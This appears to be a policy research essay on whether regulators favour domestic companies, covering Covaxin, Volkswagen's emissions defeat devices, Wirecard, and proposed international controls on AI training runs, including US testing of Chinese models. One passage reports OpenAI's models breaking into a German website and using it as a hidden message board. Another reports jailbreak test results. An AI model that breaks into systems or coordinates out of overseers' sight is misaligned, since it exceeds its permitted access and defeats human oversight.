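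India had a better case for approving its domestic vaccine early, but only after January. When the regulator approved it that month, infections had fallen by about four-fifths since September. The regulator also approved the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine that day, and an Indian manufacturer already had tens of millions of doses in stock. The committee reasonably wanted a second vaccine in case the virus mutated. By late April, India was reporting more than 300,000 infections a day and was short of vaccines, so the early approval had probably saved lives by then.

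Prestige also played a part in India. In July 2020 the head of the ICMR told the hospitals that were to run the trials that he hoped to launch Covaxin by August 15, India's Independence Day, although human trials had not yet begun. He backed away from the date after scientists protested. When the regulator approved the two vaccines, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said every Indian would be proud that both were made in India. It is harder to show that officials favored Bharat in particular, because the government wanted an Indian vaccine and Bharat was the company that had one nearly ready. The ICMR's royalty gave officials another reason to want approval, but no evidence has emerged that it affected the decision.

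### How an average can hide a few favored products

These episodes are consistent with the finding that the FDA showed no home bias on average, because they happened in other countries, where the agencies had less independence or, in France's case, close ties to a particular company. Even within one country, a large study could miss favoritism of this kind.

Suppose a researcher studies 400 new drugs, 240 of them domestic, and the regulator approves five prestigious domestic drugs two years earlier than it should. This would shorten the average approval time for domestic drugs by only half a month (120 months spread over 240 drugs). That would be too small to detect in the fuller of Carpenter and colleagues' models, where the margin of error on the gap between domestic and foreign companies was about four months in either direction. The average would also give those five drugs the same weight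 as any others, even if millions of people took them.

Governments have little reason to interfere in the approval of most drugs. Few voters notice whether a new blood-pressure pill comes from an American or a Swiss company, and the regulator's staff can follow their normal procedures. A government has more reason to interfere when the product is a domestic vaccine in a pandemic, because its leader has promised the vaccine and the public is waiting for it.

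China showed both patterns at the same time. Imported drugs approved between 2017 and 2021 passed final review slightly faster than domestic ones. Yet China never approved the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine for general use on the mainland during the pandemic, even though a Chinese company had the rights to sell it there and Hong Kong was using it. The government relied on Chinese vaccines, which were less effective at preventing infection. Su and colleagues studied only approved drugs and left out the COVID-19 vaccines that China did approve, because the emergency procedure would have distorted their averages. That was sensible for a study of ordinary reviews, but it excluded the decisions in which the government had the most at stake.

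## German regulators, Volkswagen and Wirecard

A German government might have wanted to protect both Volkswagen and Wirecard. Volkswagen was the largest carmaker in an industry with about 800,000 German jobs, and Wirecard was a rare German success in financial technology. German officials had the power to investigate both companies first, but American researchers and regulators exposed Volkswagen in 2015, and a British newspaper, the *Financial Times*, led the exposure of Wirecard between 2015 and 2020.

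### How the EU approves cars

A carmaker needs a type-approval certificate before it can sell a new model in the EU. The carmaker applies to one national authority, and every other member state has to accept the certificate without making the partial checks that aviation regulators can make.

A carmaker can choose which country's authority certifies its cars. Gieseke and Gerbrandy (2017) give the fullest account of this choice in *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*, which is based on a European Parliament inquiry. Carmakers often used a particular authority for geographical or historical reasons, but some looked for low fees, speed or a flexible reading of the rules. Authorities rarely refused a certificate, because a carmaker that expected a refusal would withdraw its application. No effective system stopped it from then applying in another country.

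The carmaker usually also chose and paid the "technical service", the organization that ran or supervised the tests, often in the carmaker's own laboratory. Some technical services also sold carmakers advice on emission tests. In practice, only the authority that had approved a model could withdraw its certificate. Germany's approval authority was the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), which answers to the transport ministry.

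The emissions test was a fixed 20-minute drive on rollers in a laboratory. Diesel cars emit nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. The Euro 5 standard limited these emissions to 180 milligrams per kilometer, and the later Euro 6 standard limited them to 80. On the road, Euro 5 diesel cars emitted about 800 milligrams per kilometer on average and Euro 6 cars about 450, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019).

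### How American researchers caught Volkswagen

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three German diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment. American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx) were much stricter than Europe's, and the ICCT hoped to show Europeans that diesels could be clean. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of NOx, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly met the limit, so the testing method alone could not explain the Volkswagen results.

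After the engineers published their findings in May 2014, California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without a better explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a defeat device, which makes a car's emission controls less effective in normal driving.

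Volkswagen's software used signals such as speed, steering and running time to detect an official test. During a test it ran the emission controls fully, and at other times it cut them back. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Around 590,000 of them were in the United States, according to European Sources Online.

### What the German authorities knew and did

Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that European officials generally didn't suspect carmakers of using defeat devices. But officials had known since at least 2005 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Germany, France, Italy and Luxembourg also had evidence that carmakers were designing their emission controls around the test conditions.

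No European authority looked for defeat devices before September 2015, although American regulators had found them in cars in 1995 and in trucks in 1998. EU law allowed extra tests, and even a simple one, such as starting the standard test with a warm engine instead of a cold one, could have raised suspicion. Many cars emitted more NOx when started warm, for no good technical reason. This was one of the clues that led the EPA to question Volkswagen.

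The European Commission also had clues. In April 2012, its scientists described a diesel car that met the NOx limit only between 20 and 30°C. An official called this "a clear case" of beating the test, but the Commission did nothing further. It had no national carmaker to protect, so officials can fail to follow up such evidence even without home bias.

Germany's conduct after the scandal is more revealing. In October 2015 the KBA ordered Volkswagen to recall about 2.4 million cars in Germany, although the transport minister told the inquiry that the recall was voluntary. Germany imposed no fine under vehicle-approval law, reasoning that Volkswagen could repair the cars. But German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018, partly for internal supervision failures. The money went to the state of Lower Saxony, which holds a fifth of Volkswagen's voting rights.

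The KBA also approved a software update for the recalled cars that still weakened the emission controls in cool weather. An environmental group sued, and in February 2023 a court in Schleswig ruled that the KBA should not have approved the update for certain Volkswagen Golfs. The KBA and Volkswagen appealed. Volkswagen's original deception can't explain the KBA's approval of the update, because the KBA knew what to look for by the time it gave that approval.

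### The defense that the rules were vague

EU law allowed a carmaker to weaken emission controls if this was necessary to protect the engine and keep the car safe. Nearly all carmakers told the inquiry that they used this exception. Some cars switched off their emission controls below 17°C, a threshold that temperatures in northern Europe stay under for much of the year. Germany argued that the law didn't require carmakers to use the best available parts before claiming the exception. Until 2016, the law also didn't require them to disclose most of these settings.

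This is a reasonable defense for some of the temperature settings, but not for software that detected the test to pass it. Vague rules also seem unlikely to have held regulators back, since no member state had asked the Commission to clarify the exception before the scandal. The EU's highest court has since ruled that carmakers can use the exception only to avoid immediate risks of damage or accident (ICCT, *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities*, 2023).

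### Whether other European countries were stricter

Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom had also approved Volkswagen group cars without detecting the software, and the Commission later began legal action against all three and Germany for not penalizing the company. Luxembourg has no large carmaker of its own, so home bias is a poor explanation for its conduct. But its authority competes for applications, and the fees from foreign carmakers give it a reason to be lenient with them.

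Several countries retested diesel cars after the scandal. By early 2017, no authority had concluded that any car it had approved contained an illegal device, except the Volkswagen models already exposed. The KBA did accuse Fiat Chrysler of using one in cars that Italy had approved. Italy disagreed, and the KBA could not withdraw an Italian certificate.

This dispute suggests that authorities were gentler with cars they had approved themselves. They might have been protecting domestic companies or defending their own past decisions, as the FAA may have done with the 737 MAX. The KBA later became tougher on German companies. In 2018, for example, Germany ordered Daimler to recall about 238,000 Mercedes diesels in the country.

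Gerbrandy, the inquiry's co-author, complained that member states put their car industries ahead of citizens and air quality, as L24's *Car emissions scandal* reports. The negotiations over a new on-road emissions test support this. More than half of the group that developed the test came from industry, and the inquiry blamed lobbying for part of the delay. The Commission proposed a temporary NOx limit of 128 milligrams per kilometer for the test, but the EU settled on 168. Eleven governments, including France, Italy and Spain but not Germany, had strongly opposed the stricter proposal.

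### American regulators had a car industry too

Strict diesel rules cost American carmakers less than they cost German carmakers. Diesels made up more than half of new car sales in almost every EU country, but few Americans bought them and American carmakers made few. Mary Nichols, who then led California's air regulator, recalled that Chancellor Angela Merkel complained to her in 2010 that the state's NOx limits were hurting German carmakers.

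The American penalties were also severe. Volkswagen paid a civil penalty of $1.45 billion and a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, or about $7,200 per affected American car. The day before the EPA accused Volkswagen, General Motors had agreed to pay the Justice Department $900 million over faulty ignition switches linked to 124 deaths. The gap is a fair reason to ask whether American authorities favored a domestic company, but it doesn't prove they did, because the two cases came under different laws.

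The EPA may have found it easier to be strict with Volkswagen, but it has also punished American companies for the same offense. Its 1995 case was against General Motors, and several of the truck-engine makers it pursued in 1998 were American. In 2024 the American engine maker Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion over defeat devices in pickup trucks, more than Volkswagen's civil penalty.

### What the EU changed

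The EU adopted a new vehicle-approval law in 2018 that took effect on September 1, 2020. The table compares the old and new systems, using details from Just Auto's *EU regulation on vehicle approval starts*, Autovista24's *European Commission gains greater authority over approval of new car models* (2018) and EUbusiness.

| | Before September 2020 | Since September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act against an illegal model | Mainly the authority that approved it | Any member state on its own territory, and the Commission across the EU |
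| National checks on cars already on sale | No fixed minimum | At least one for every 40,000 new vehicles registered |
| Fines | National governments only | Also the Commission, up to €30,000 per vehicle |
| Who pays for approval tests | The carmaker | The carmaker |

National authorities still approve new models, whereas the ECB took over direct supervision of the largest banks. A country that registers 3 million vehicles a year has to check only 75. The Commission can fine a carmaker only if no member state does, so a government might be able to shield a domestic company by fining it a modest amount first.

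The Commission has used its power to test vehicles. Its science service, the JRC, published results from a year of emissions testing in *European market surveillance of motor vehicles* and covered safety checks from 2019 to 2021 in *Vehicle Safety Market Surveillance Yearly Report*. Evidence that the Commission has fined anyone is much harder to find. Member states had to report by September 2025 on how they were applying the new law, but only three did, according to Teffer (2026), a journalist who requested the reports from the Commission.

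The on-road test, a separate reform that began in 2017, had a clearer effect. By November 2018, 463 diesel models on sale in Germany had met the temporary limit of 168 milligrams, while earlier Euro 6 diesels averaged about 450 on the road. This improvement didn't depend on moving approval away from national authorities, because dirty cars were less likely to pass the harder test whichever authority the carmaker chose.

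### Wirecard and the *Financial Times*

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments. In countries where it had no license, it claimed to work through partner companies that passed customers' payments along and owed it commissions. Much of this business was fictitious. The missing €1.9 billion was supposedly held for Wirecard in trustee accounts.

Two German bodies shared responsibility for checking companies' accounts. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private organization, examined the accounts first. BaFin, the national financial regulator, could ask FREP to examine a company and could take over the examination if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. BaFin also investigated market manipulation, and it answered to the finance ministry.

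The *Financial Times* began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015. FREP examined the company's 2014 accounts and found no errors. In February 2017 a German magazine raised similar doubts. When BaFin asked FREP whether these doubts affected its conclusion, FREP said they didn't. In September 2018 Wirecard joined the DAX, an index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies.

The table uses the dates in *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator.

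| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 30, 2019 | The *Financial Times* reports suspected forged contracts at Wirecard in Singapore |
| February 1 | BaFin begins investigating possible market manipulation against Wirecard |
| February 15 | BaFin asks FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018 |
| February 18 | BaFin bans short selling of Wirecard shares for two months |
| March 29 | The *Financial Times* questions whether the partner business is real |
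| April 10 | BaFin files a criminal complaint against traders and two journalists |
| October 15 | The *Financial Times* publishes internal documents about the partner business |
| April 28, 2020 | Wirecard publishes a special audit by the accounting firm KPMG |
| June 2 | BaFin files a criminal complaint against Wirecard |
| June 22 | Wirecard admits that the €1.9 billion probably doesn't exist |
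| June 25 | Wirecard files for insolvency |

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price, so they profit from bad news. BaFin suspected that some were working with journalists to drive Wirecard's price down. It had never banned short selling of a single company's shares before. Munich prosecutors had passed on to BaFin Wirecard's own allegation that journalists were trying to extort money from the company. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the two *Financial Times* journalists in September 2020.

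BaFin filed a complaint against the journalists ten weeks after the first Singapore article, but took 16 months to file one against Wirecard. Singapore's police, who had the same newspaper reports, searched Wirecard's offices there within ten days. The police had search powers that BaFin and FREP lacked when they examined accounts, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. BaFin had asked for an examination of Wirecard's accounts before it banned short selling, so it hadn't simply taken the company's side.

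### What ESMA found

ESMA reviewed the German authorities' handling of Wirecard in 2020 and found that both BaFin and FREP had enough skilled staff, so a lack of resources is a weaker excuse than it was for the Irish bank regulator. FREP had missed warning signs in the international press and had not been skeptical enough when it examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts. The *Financial Times* raised serious doubts about Wirecard's partner business in March 2019, but FREP and BaFin didn't extend their examination to it until October. FREP then waited for KPMG's audit, which took another six months.

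BaFin's staff sometimes failed to share information. The team responsible for company accounts did not know about some press reports on Wirecard, even ones that were followed by a sharp fall in its share price. A few employees in the market-abuse team traded Wirecard shares or related investments. BaFin said their managers had reviewed the trades for insider dealing, but it did not keep track of which shares its employees owned.

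ESMA also looked for political interference. BaFin sent the finance ministry at least 17 reports about Wirecard between 2016 and 2020, and sometimes told it about actions before taking them. ESMA saw a "heightened risk of influence" but found no evidence that the ministry had tried to influence BaFin. But ESMA had no full record of telephone calls between the ministry and BaFin, so it could easily have missed informal pressure.

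ESMA's review covered accounting supervision but not the short-selling ban, which was probably BaFin's most damaging decision. ESMA had issued a positive opinion on the ban in February 2019, so it was not a fully independent judge of the affair. Its support also weakens the case that BaFin imposed the ban out of home bias, since ESMA has no national champion to protect.

Politicians helped Wirecard in other ways. Merkel raised the company's planned expansion into China during a visit to Beijing in September 2019, after a former minister had lobbied for it. Vixio's *EU Financial Supervisor Satisfied With Germany's Post-Wirecard Progress* mentions that Merkel was later criticized as naive about lobbying. Her help shows that the government wanted Wirecard to succeed, but not that this made BaFin lenient. BaFin had also investigated short sellers who attacked other German companies, so it may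 have been suspicious of short sellers in general.

### Fraud and divided responsibility

FREP argued that the law had set it up to find accounting errors, not elaborate fraud by managers. It depended on companies to cooperate truthfully, and Wirecard gave it false information. Wirecard also deceived its auditor, EY, which approved the 2018 accounts in April 2019. According to Gulf Times' *EU watchdog slams Germany for lapses in Wirecard fraud*, prosecutors suspected the former chief executive, Markus Braun, and others of defrauding creditors of €3.2 billion, and the suspects denied it.

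This defense is stronger for the early years than for 2019. By October of that year, the *Financial Times* had contacted customers listed in Wirecard's internal documents. Of 34 supposed customers of one partner in Dubai, 15 said they had never heard of the partner, and eight had closed before Wirecard recorded business with them. Reporters had also looked for partners' offices in Dubai and the Philippines and found them tiny or nonexistent. Regulators could have made similar inquiries, or asked foreign authorities to make them, without first uncovering the whole fraud.

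BaFin's main defense was that FREP had primary responsibility. FREP gave it too little information to judge whether to take over. BaFin also said it needed more than press articles to report a company to prosecutors, although it had passed some of the articles on to them. ESMA accepted that the divided system was a weakness, but thought BaFin should have asked FREP for another examination between 2016 and 2018.

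Responsibility for preventing money laundering was even less clear. In May 2020 BaFin and a district government in Bavaria were still discussing which of them supervised Wirecard. They had not settled the question when the company filed for insolvency.

Germany has since abolished the two-level system and put BaFin in sole charge of checking company accounts. In July 2024, ESMA found that BaFin had become more independent of companies and the government (IEU Monitoring, 2024). According to Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke*, ESMA still wanted greater independence from the government and stricter disclosure of employees' share trading.

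## Who would approve AI training exemptions, and how governments treat their own developers

Aviation regulators let the manufacturer's home country judge an aircraft first, and euro-area governments supervised their own large banks until 2014. Researchers who have drafted limits on AI training disagree about whether home governments should judge their own developers. Under the strictest draft, no country could approve exemptions for its own developers on its own authority. Other drafts would leave most decisions to national regulators, so it matters how governments treat their AI companies today.

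### Approval by American and Chinese inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. The draft sorts training runs by the number of calculations they use, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

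The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a low limit, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ to train its V3 model. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The same chips would need about two years to reach the upper limit.

A training run between the two limits needs permission. The developer's government first reports it to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, and hands over all the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the run's size. Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the facility. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must approve the run in writing before training starts. Either can refuse or demand changes. During the run, the technical body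 can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying.

The technical body can also grant exceptions, including for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft mentions exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the body's director considers safe. But the body answers to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, and either country can veto an exception. The council also appoints and can recall the director, and it pays for the body's work.

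An American agency therefore could not exempt an American developer without China's consent. This is a much stronger check than European regulators had on the Boeing 737 MAX, because Chinese inspectors would see the code before training began, whereas the European regulators accepted most of the FAA's findings afterward. If the two governments disagreed, the training run would not happen, which is the safer outcome if the main worry is dangerous AI.

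The weakness is that both inspectors come from governments with AI industries of their own. China could block an American medical project to hold back a competitor, and the United States could retaliate. The two might also trade approvals for their favorite companies. A developer in France or Japan would need permission from both governments, each with competing companies to protect, and its own government would have no vote unless it joined the council.

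Home governments would keep a good deal of responsibility even under this draft. They would have to find and register large groups of AI chips and report planned training runs. Each would also have to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce limits on AI research, according to MIRI's *Summary*. A government could protect a developer by not reporting a run. The draft tries to prevent this with short-notice inspections, whistleblower protections and independent intelligence work by the United States and China.

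### Proposals with a larger national role

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose extending a system of standards, licensing and liability worldwide. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies or projects, and national regulators would deal with the developers. Other countries could refuse to import goods made using AI from an uncertified country and stop selling that country specialized hardware.

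Trager and colleagues borrow from existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which audits whether a country has adequate aviation laws, inspectors and procedures. ICAO doesn't check individual aircraft, so its audits would not have revealed the fault in the MAX. A certified country could likewise have a well-designed AI regulator that makes one very bad decision for a favored company. The penalty is also so large that other governments might hesitate to use it, and few would cut off trade in American goods because they disagreed with one American license.

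A 2023 draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil leaves even more to national governments. It would ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. For systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, each country would make its own developers show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits. Further negotiations would set up an international agency, which could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI safely. National governments would therefore not decide on exceptions above the limit.

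*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers and could pause dangerous projects. Much would depend on whether a developer's home institute led the audit. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, describes countries implementing the limits domestically while others verify compliance.

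| Proposal | Who judges the developer | Outside check on the home government |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree | Either country can veto an exception |
| Trager and colleagues | National regulator | International body certifies the country |
| Miotti and Wasil | National regulator, below 10²⁴ FLOP | International agency, still to be negotiated |
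| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Network of national institutes | Other institutes in the network |

None of these proposals lets each government freely exempt its own developers from a ban. But a government that refuses to let foreign inspectors read its companies' code would probably prefer a proposal closer to the national versions, and negotiations could easily move in that direction.

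### The American center for testing AI

The nearest American equivalent of a national approver is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing.

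The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its duties have barely changed. According to the center's page on the website of NIST, its parent institute, CAISSI tests AI systems for risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

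The Irish bank regulator had a similar double role before 2008, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety forbids it for nuclear regulators. The center's instructions go further in that they name the country whose industry they favor. They also single out "adversaries' SI systems" for checks on backdoors and malign foreign influence. A foreign government could reasonably doubt that such an agency could judge an American training run impartially.

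However, the center has no power to approve anything, so its biased mandate isn't evidence of biased approvals. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the government can't block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). A House committee advanced a bill that month to put the center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill covers evaluations of both American and foreign-adversary systems but keeps agreements with developers voluntary (House Science Committee, 2026).

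The center is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 it lost a new director within days of hiring him, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November, two former officials said, the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear White House officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the center more money and attention.

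### How the center judges Chinese models

The center has tested Chinese and American models on the same tasks, so its results can be checked directly for home bias. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standardized tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the American models were better at almost everything. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

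The differences are large, and nothing suggests that the center invented them. But Lutnick used the results to promote American AI, announcing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The center also counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, but its main findings include no similar count for American politics. It had published the evaluation because it was required to study Chinese models under Trump's AI plan.

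The center's next major test of DeepSeek gives a better idea of its methods. It estimates a model's ability in much the same way as an examiner who grades students on questions of varying difficulty. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* depends on the gap between the model's ability, θᵢ, and the task's difficulty, δⱼ:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The center converts the abilities into a score, and each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 12 times DeepSeek's. The center concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of two months.

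The choice of tests explains much of this disagreement. DeepSeek slightly outscored Opus 4.6 in three mathematics competitions. But on PortBench, an unpublished programming test that the center built, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Keeping a test private stops developers from training on the questions, but also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair.

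On balance, this looks like careful work. The center chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that DeepSeek was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests, an awkward result for American companies.

In July 2026 the center and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the latest leading models at cyberattacks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of text models and cost 40% less. The assessment and the ranking measure different skills, so both can be right. Britain is a close American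 ally, but its participation makes the cyber result harder to dismiss as American marketing.

The center's choice of what to publish is more suspicious than its testing methods. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop releasing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Yet the center then released its findings on Kimi K3 and on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which it also placed behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). In 2024, by contrast, its predecessor and the British institute published a joint test of OpenAI's o1.

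One innocent explanation is that anyone can download these Chinese models, whereas American companies often give the center confidential access before release and might stop if it published the results. Even so, the public learns about the weaknesses of Chinese models and hears little about those of American ones.

### France, Germany and Italy in the AI Act talks

In November 2023, when the EU was close to agreeing on its AI Act, the European Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper reported by Reuters, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first.

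Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were promising young developers, and both had lobbied for lighter rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and owned shares in it. President Emmanuel Macron argued publicly that Europe should not regulate technology it would then fail to produce. The governments were therefore open about wanting to help domestic companies.

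However, the same leniency would have applied to OpenAI and Google, which had far more powerful models and more to lose from strict rules, so a study comparing how the three governments treated domestic and foreign developers would have found no difference. The case is better evidence that concern for a domestic company can weaken rules for its foreign rivals too. Mistral's position as a European champion also became less clear in February 2024, when it announced a partnership with Microsoft.

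The three governments lost most of the argument. The final law requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this group. The law keeps a code of practice as one way to show compliance. The European Commission, not national regulators, supervises these models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine their developers. The EU gave supervision to a central authority from the start, instead of waiting for a crisis as it did with banks. But developers don't need anyone's permission under the law to train a model.

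The law also leaves out AI systems made only for military, defense or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions in many other countries, where the rules for military AI are often unpublished. If a moratorium on training had such an exclusion, a national approver might never see the training runs its government cares about most.

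### China's registration of AI services

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. Companies must also keep their models' answers in line with "core socialist values".

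The Chinese government relaxed these rules before they took effect. An earlier draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version calls for effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they can train a model of any size without registering it.

Home bias is hard to detect in China because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots on the mainland, which leaves few comparable foreign applicants. But the rules show that a government can be strict with its own companies about one risk and relaxed about another. Chinese officials examine domestic chatbots for political content before launch, a review American developers don't face at home. We can infer little from this about how strictly they would examine a training run that might produce a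 dangerous but politically compliant model.

### Regulators who depend on the developer's information

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by developers or by assessors they choose. An agency approving training exemptions would face the same difficulty as the FAA, which relied on Boeing to identify the new and risky parts of the 737 MAX.

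Publishing a developer's evidence would let outsiders check an approval, but some of it may be dangerous to publish. For example, a company might show its home regulator internal data on how it made its models improve faster. If competitors could use that data to build more powerful AI, the company would have a better reason for secrecy than Boeing had. But if the data stayed secret, foreign governments would have to trust the home regulator's judgment that the training run was safe.

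Developers can also delay reporting bad news. In May 2026, OpenAI's models broke into a German website and used it as a message board for one another. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a September Reuters report that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier and kept it quiet. The German government therefore depended on an American company to tell it what had happened.

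The American government also relies on private companies for some of its tests. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a 600-question test of how much a model could help a novice with potentially dangerous chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale built it with the government's testing center, which chose the subject. The best models got about 67% right, and models usually answered even when they identified possible harmful uses.

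Those results are unfavorable to the industry, so they give no sign that Scale made the test easy. But Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. An approver that used such tests to decide on exemptions would be relying on a company partly owned by one of the applicants.

The government's rules for testing are also hard to examine. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating models but would not reveal its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It invited AI companies to review the framework (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*). In November the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an earlier agreement (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information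 on AI Testing Framework*).

Secrecy may protect some details that would help attackers, but the companies had a chance to comment on rules that the public can't read. Irish bank regulators also consulted the industry privately in 2006, then dropped a proposal it disliked. Outsiders can't tell whether anything similar happened here.

### When governments act against their own developers

American officials do sometimes take on American AI companies. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, Tech Policy Press reported that month. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The eight attorneys general accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The courts have not ruled, but the lawsuits are costly and very public, and a government that wanted only to shield its leading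 developer would not bring them.

State governments have different incentives from a national approver, though. In banking, state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, probably because they worried about local jobs. In AI, states seem to be stricter than the federal government. Few states have many jobs at AI developers to lose, and parents in every state worry about chatbots. A federal agency would care more about competition from China and the industry's value to the whole economy.

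Federal policy has been friendlier to developers. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and past orders to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the commission cited the plan when it canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. The same month, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration was trying to protect the industry from other American officials as well as foreign ones.

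But the federal government doesn't favor every American developer. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label normally given to companies linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

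The dispute is better evidence that a government can favor some domestic companies over others than that federal officials would be strict about safety, since they punished Anthropic for imposing too many restrictions. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order, though it said the deal included similar limits on surveillance and weapons. A national approver under the same political leadership might exempt companies that cooperate with the government and refuse those that don't. Foreign governments could not then expect leniency toward every American developer, but the favored ones might get even more of it.

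The government's testing program suggests that it has no settled list of favorites, and one dispute can't establish that it does. The center had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024. By June 2026 it had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These agreements let the government examine most of the leading American models, but don't require it to act on what it finds.

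## How a national approver's incentives would work: a simple model

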